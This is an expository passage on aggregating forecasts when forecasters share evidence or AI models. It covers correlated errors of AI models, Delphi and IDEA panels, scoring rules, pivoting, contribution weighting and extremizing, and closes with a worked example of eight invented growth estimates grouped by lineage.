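Forecasters who never read one another's work may still consult the same AI models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and compared their probabilities with the known outcomes. The average error correlation between pairs of models was 0.77. It was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

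By the formula, three models with that correlation are worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

independent ones. Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3, which is actually the upper limit for any number of such models.

The correlation probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because Spiro measured error against outcomes, which count as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose each event is as uncertain as a coin toss, and two forecasters' estimates miss the true probability of 0.5 by independent errors of about 0.2. Whether or not an event happens, both estimates will be about 0.5 away from the outcome in the same direction. Across many such events, their measured errors will have a correlation of 0.86, even though their mistakes about the probability are unrelated.

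The Metaculus community's average squared error on these questions was 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models, so unavoidable chance can hardly account for more than 0.084. Subtracting that much from the models' errors, as a rough correction, leaves a correlation of about 0.5, which would make the three models worth about one and a half independent ones. All three also overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

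Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Method may explain part of the difference, because Broomell and Budescu cite far higher correlations for human experts. Spiro also used only one prompt, and the models are now well behind the best available. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but their errors won't necessarily be more independent. As each model makes fewer mistakes of its own, a larger share of the remaining error comes from surprises that no model could have predicted.

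Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after the beginning of February 2023. Community forecasts moved toward the answers that the AI models later gave, but they also moved toward the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant remaining movement toward the models' answers.

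This test could easily have missed a real effect, because it had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. It also used forecasts made within months of ChatGPT's release, when few people can have relied on it for forecasting. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, so they had less reason to defer to a model. The result is therefore weak evidence about analysts in 2026 who use AI every day.

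Spiro also compared which subjects people and models were most biased about. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns already had a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. Five subjects are too few to prove much, but the similarity would make sense if the models had absorbed common human views from their training data. An analyst who asks a model what companies will spend on AI in 2030 might then get back a version of published forecasts and mistake it for a second opinion.

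### Discounting advice that may be recycled

People who know that others use the same AI can adjust for it. Wang adds a shared AI signal to the earlier cascade model of stock recommendations. Some analysts consult the AI, and the others do their own research. Later analysts see the recommendations but don't know who used the AI.

When analysts use the same AI, a run of identical recommendations could reflect several pieces of research or one AI answer repeated. Analysts who understand this treat the run as weaker evidence and rely on their own research for longer. But the AI also makes such runs more common. In Wang's model, which effect is stronger depends on how accurate the AI is and how many analysts use it.

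If the AI is less accurate than an analyst's own research, a few analysts using it can make the group less likely to settle on the wrong answer, because discounting delays the cascade. This holds only if analysts choose at random, with equal probability, when the odds are even. If they follow their own research instead, any use of the AI raises the risk of a wrong answer. Once more than half of them consult it, the risk is higher under either rule.

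If each analyst's own research is right 70 percent of the time and the AI is right more than 84.5 percent of the time, the group is wrong exactly as often as the AI. With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, the group is wrong 10 percent of the time, however few analysts consult it. That is better than the 15.5 percent in the earlier example without AI, but much worse than the less than 3 percent for a majority of 21 analysts who work separately.

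Between those two levels, a more accurate AI can make the group more likely to be wrong. In Wang's example, where a tenth of analysts use the AI, there are two points at which a slight increase in its accuracy raises the chance of a wrong outcome by about 3 or 4 percentage points.

Wang's analysts know what share of their colleagues use the AI and how accurate it is, so they can discount by the right amount. Readers of institutional forecasts seldom know either. Discounting correctly keeps a reader from being overconfident, but the average still lacks the research that analysts would have done without the AI.

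## How should forecasts be collected, combined and read?

The best time to protect the independence of forecasts is before anyone publishes them, because a panel's organizer can control what members see and record what they relied on. Someone who combines finished forecasts has to estimate how much they overlap, and someone who only reads them has to infer the overlap from the footnotes.

### Private answers before discussion

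In the Delphi method, panelists answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, often over several rounds. The organizer then averages the final answers. Because nobody has to speak after the most senior member, a cascade is less likely than in a meeting.

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews experiments on Delphi panels. In 12 studies, the panels did better than a simple average of estimates from people who had no contact with each other; they did worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. These counts are only a rough guide, because the experiments varied in how expert the panelists were and what feedback they got.

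On Estimize, seeing other people's forecasts made the consensus less accurate. One likely reason is that users could look before they had settled on a number of their own. An organizer who keeps the forecasts people made before and after seeing each other's can later check which average was closer to the outcome.

A newer variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), puts more weight on reasons. Panelists research a question and privately give a low value, a high value and a best guess. They then see the group's answers, question one another's evidence and make a second private estimate. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested it with 76 people in eight random groups, who estimated 14 future quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and water temperature. Group averages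 were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and discussion improved both. Some of the gain came from discovering that people had read the same question differently, a problem that also affected the forecasts of connected devices. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) found that the protocol did well on geopolitical questions compared with both a plain average and a prediction market. All these questions could be checked fairly soon, so the tests provide little evidence about forecasts for 2040.

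### What to record, reward and publish

The case for recording sources rests more on logic than on experiments. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip land heads. Each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The best combined forecast is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. Their individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so combining them correctly requires a record of what each forecaster saw. For a technology forecast, that record would include the datasets and any AI model the forecaster used, and the other forecasts they had seen.

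Rewards should make honesty the best policy. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70 percent likely, and compare two penalties:

| Penalty | Expected penalty for reporting 70% | Expected penalty for reporting 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the outcome (the Brier score) | 0.21 | 0.30 |
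| Plain distance from the outcome | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The second rule rewards forecasters for claiming certainty, though it looks as reasonable as the first. Satopää and colleagues cite weather forecasters, bookmakers and experienced bridge players as groups whose probabilities match how often things happen. All of them get frequent feedback, which may matter as much as the scoring.

A proper score no longer reliably rewards honest forecasts if only the top scorer wins a prize, because exaggerating can then improve a forecaster's chance of winning. Estimize deliberately encouraged some exaggeration. Da and Huang describe a points system that compared each forecast with Wall Street's consensus and exponentially increased both rewards and penalties for bold forecasts, which helps explain why users tended to exaggerate. An organizer who instead rewards individual accuracy should hide the consensus,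 since copying from it is usually an easy way to become more accurate.

Publishing individual forecasts lets outsiders see disagreements that a median hides, such as the wide ones among experts on the LEAP panel. It also lets them measure which forecasters improve the combined forecast. The European Central Bank publishes each response to its survey of professional forecasters, with ID numbers that let researchers track a forecaster across years. The organizer should release the answers only after the round closes, so that later respondents don't anchor on them.

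### Asking forecasters to predict one another

A plain average of forecasts counts shared evidence once for every forecaster who used it. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, correct for this by asking each person for their own forecast and their guess at the average of everyone else's.

The ten forecasters from the previous section show why this helps. They have all read a report with a figure of 100, and their private results average 120. Each gives the report and their own result equal weight, so their forecasts average 110. To guess what the others will forecast, each forecaster averages the report's figure with a guess about the others' private results. Each forecaster's best guess about those results is their own forecast. Since these forecasts average 110, their guesses about one another average halfway between 100 and 110, or 105.

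The guesses are closer to the shared report than the forecasts are, so the gap between the average guess and the average forecast shows which way the report shifts the forecasts. The "minimal pivot" moves the average forecast away from the average guess by the size of that gap. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes moving it twice as far. The last column gives the error variance when each of the eleven pieces of evidence has a variance of 1.

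| Method | Calculation | Result | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | | 110 | 0.275 |
| Minimal pivot | 2 × 110 − 105 | 115 | 0.119 |
| Neutral pivot | 3 × 110 − 2 × 105 | 120 | 0.100 |
| Seeing all the evidence | (100 + 10 × 120) / 11 | 118.2 | 0.091 |

Asking each forecaster one extra question could hardly achieve more than this, but the example assumes that forecasters reason perfectly about one another. Rilling proves that in a large crowd of such forecasters, the neutral pivot is the largest correction of its kind whose expected error never exceeds the plain average's, whatever the mix of shared and private evidence. That proof doesn't cover a group of only eight institutions.

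In data from real people, the neutral pivot beat the plain average in all twelve datasets that Rilling tried. It cut the typical error by 27 percent in one experiment with biased coins, where the researchers controlled who saw which flips. It cut the error by 12.5 percent for the prices of pictured groceries and by 9 percent for calories in pictured food. The only forecasts of real future events were for college basketball games, where the cuts were 3 percent and less than 1 percent.

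Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, apply a similar idea to questions with a few possible answers. They ask people to vote and to predict the vote, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, people might be asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many believe it is and expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outvoted. If 60 percent vote "yes" but the average prediction was 75 percent, "no" is more popular than predicted, so the method correctly picks "no."

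Across 490 questions, this rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent on state capitals and 14 percent on general knowledge. A test on art prices is closer to institutional forecasting. The average art professional had a 30 percent chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. All the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so majority voting counted that shared knowledge once per person instead of once overall.

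Neither method needs a track record, which makes them attractive for distant questions. But they can't supply evidence that nobody has. An institution could also promote its favorite answer by dishonestly predicting low support for it, and Prelec and colleagues suggest scoring the predictions for accuracy to discourage this. Both methods also depend on a blind round, because forecasters who have just seen the group's average will repeat it as their prediction of what others will say, and the correction will disappear.

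### Weighting by contribution

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, use track records, but they measure how much each person improves the group instead of how accurate that person is alone. For a yes-or-no event that happens, their score for the group is

score = 100 − 100 × (1 − average probability)²

Budescu and Chen measure a forecaster's contribution by how much the group's score changes when that person is left out. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60, 60 and 90 percent, and it happens. Their average forecast is 70 percent, which scores 91 out of 100. Without the third person, the average would have been 60 percent and scored 84, so that person contributed 7 points. Without either of the others, the average would have been 75 percent and scored 93.75, so each of them contributed −2.75 points. Budescu and Chen average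 each person's contributions over many events, drop everyone whose average is negative and weight the rest in proportion to their averages.

A test of contribution weights used 104 current events and 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten of them. The weights closed 28 percent of the gap between the plain average's score and a perfect one. Weights based on individual accuracy made the average worse, probably because forecasters' answers are so alike that everyone scores well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. Contribution weights favor people who were right when the rest were wrong. On 90 later events, the weighted forecast beat the plain average 71 times, but it did worse on questions about the economy.

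In the European Central Bank's survey, a harder test, contribution weights closed 7 percent of the gap for inflation and 2 percent for economic growth. For growth, both averages scored below a forecast that gave every range of outcomes the same probability. Only 27 percent of the forecasters made positive contributions on both inflation and growth, so a good record on one quantity is a weak reason to trust a forecaster on another.

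The method also rewards lucky contrarians when few questions have resolved. If 100 people toss a coin to choose a side on each of five questions, about three will be right on all five. The problem is worse for AI because a single correct prediction in 2022 of fast progress in language models would have produced a good record on many questions at once.

### When to push an average away from 50 percent

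Averaged probabilities are often too cautious. In the coin example, two people who saw different flips both say 2/3, and so does their average, but together they have evidence for 4/5. Extremizing corrects this by moving the average closer to 0 or 100 percent. A common formula is

new odds = (old odds)^a

where a is above 1. Odds of 2 to 1 with a = 2 become 4 to 1, or 80 percent, which is right for two different flips. Ten different flips would justify a = 10 and odds of 1,024 to 1, as with Goldman's ten independent experts. But if all ten people saw the same flip, the right value is a = 1, and any push makes the forecast overconfident.

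Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, show that shared evidence can even make the average forecast too extreme. Two experts initially think every default rate equally likely, and each then sees two loans. One sees two defaults and puts the chance that the next loan defaults at 75 percent. The other sees one default and says 50 percent. Their average is 62.5 percent. If they saw four different loans, three defaulted, and the right answer is 67 percent. If they had one loan in common, they saw only three, of which two defaulted, and the right answer is 60 percent.

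In the more general model of Lichtendahl and colleagues, the transformed probabilities of k equally good experts whose information has correlation ρ should get a total weight of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). This has the same form as the effective number of forecasts. Ten experts would get a weight of 10 if their information were uncorrelated, but only 1.8 with a correlation of 0.5, so the correlation is needed to know how far to adjust the combined forecast. Lichtendahl and colleagues could estimate suitable weights for computer models that predicted loan defaults because they had more than a million loans with known outcomes, but nobody has comparable data for forecasts of new technologies.

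The push can also go in the wrong direction. It should go away from the base rate, the probability everyone would give without special evidence, which is seldom 50 percent. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, where it rains on about 10 percent of days. If two forecasters with separate evidence both say 30 percent, each has evidence that rain is more likely than usual, and their combined evidence supports about 62 percent. The formula above, with a = 2, instead lowers the forecast to 16 percent.

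Satopää and colleagues note that extremizing has improved group forecasts of international events. It could have made forecasts about AI worse. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Extremizing with a = 2 would have cut that forecast to about 0.06 percent.

### Reading eight published estimates

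Readers of published reports can often trace the inputs to institutions' forecasts, though they can't hide the consensus from the institutions or ask them to predict one another's forecasts. Below are eight invented estimates of how many percentage points AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade.

| Institution | Estimate | Main input | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | 0.3 | A university's ratings of which tasks AI can do | Task ratings |
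| Central bank | 0.2 | The same ratings, with slower adoption | Task ratings |
| International agency | 0.3 | The same ratings and the ministry's figure for savings | Task ratings |
| Think tank | 0.4 | The same ratings, with faster adoption | Task ratings |
| Investment bank | 0.3 | The average of the ministry, central bank and think tank | Task ratings |
| Consultancy | 1.6 | Its own survey of managers | Managers' survey |
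| Brokerage | 1.4 | The consultancy's survey, reduced for optimism | Managers' survey |
| Research institute | 0.9 | Growth after electricity and computers spread | History |

The plain average is 0.68. To stop the university's ratings from counting five times, the reader first averages within each lineage, which gives 0.3, 1.5 and 0.9. The average of those three figures is 0.9.

Grouping the estimates by lineage changes the margin of error more than it changes the average. A common way to estimate an average's typical error is to divide the standard deviation of the figures by the square root of their number. This gives 0.2 if the eight estimates are treated as independent and 0.35 if they are grouped into three lineages, though three figures are too few to measure the error reliably.

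All three lineages could also be wrong together, for example because none of them allows for AI speeding up research. Readers can't work out the size of such a shared error from the published numbers, so they have to judge it themselves. Past forecasts of fast-changing markets were often off by a factor of two, which makes 0.5 points a reasonable guess here. Unrelated errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and √(0.35² + 0.5²) is about 0.6. The resulting estimate is 0.9, give or take 0.6, compared with 0.7, give or take 0.2, from a plain average.

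The grouping may be wrong, since reports don't always name their sources. The next table shows what the average would have been if the reader had known more.

| What the reader missed | Number of lineages | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.90 |
| The research institute took its adoption speed from the managers' survey and belongs with it | 2 | 0.80 |
| The brokerage ran its own survey | 4 | 1.05 |
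| The central bank and the think tank each rated the tasks themselves | 5 | 0.66 |

The last correction returns the result to roughly the plain average, because two of the low estimates are separate evidence after all. None of the mistakes moves the result by more than 0.25 points, less than half the margin of 0.6, so a reader who is unsure about one or two sources can still use the method.

Weighting lineages equally can also undervalue a method that many institutions chose for good reason. Five institutions may have compared the alternatives and found the university's ratings best, which by Coady's argument is some evidence in the ratings' favor. Grouping reduces the ratings' share of the total from five-eighths to one-third, and it would give the same third to a careless method that nobody else wanted to use, so an institution could gain influence by choosing an eccentric method. If the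 reader thinks the ratings are the strongest evidence, giving them half the weight and the other two lineages a quarter each lowers the average to 0.75. Choosing such weights before looking at the estimates is safest, because afterward it is tempting to favor the lineage with the most agreeable answer.
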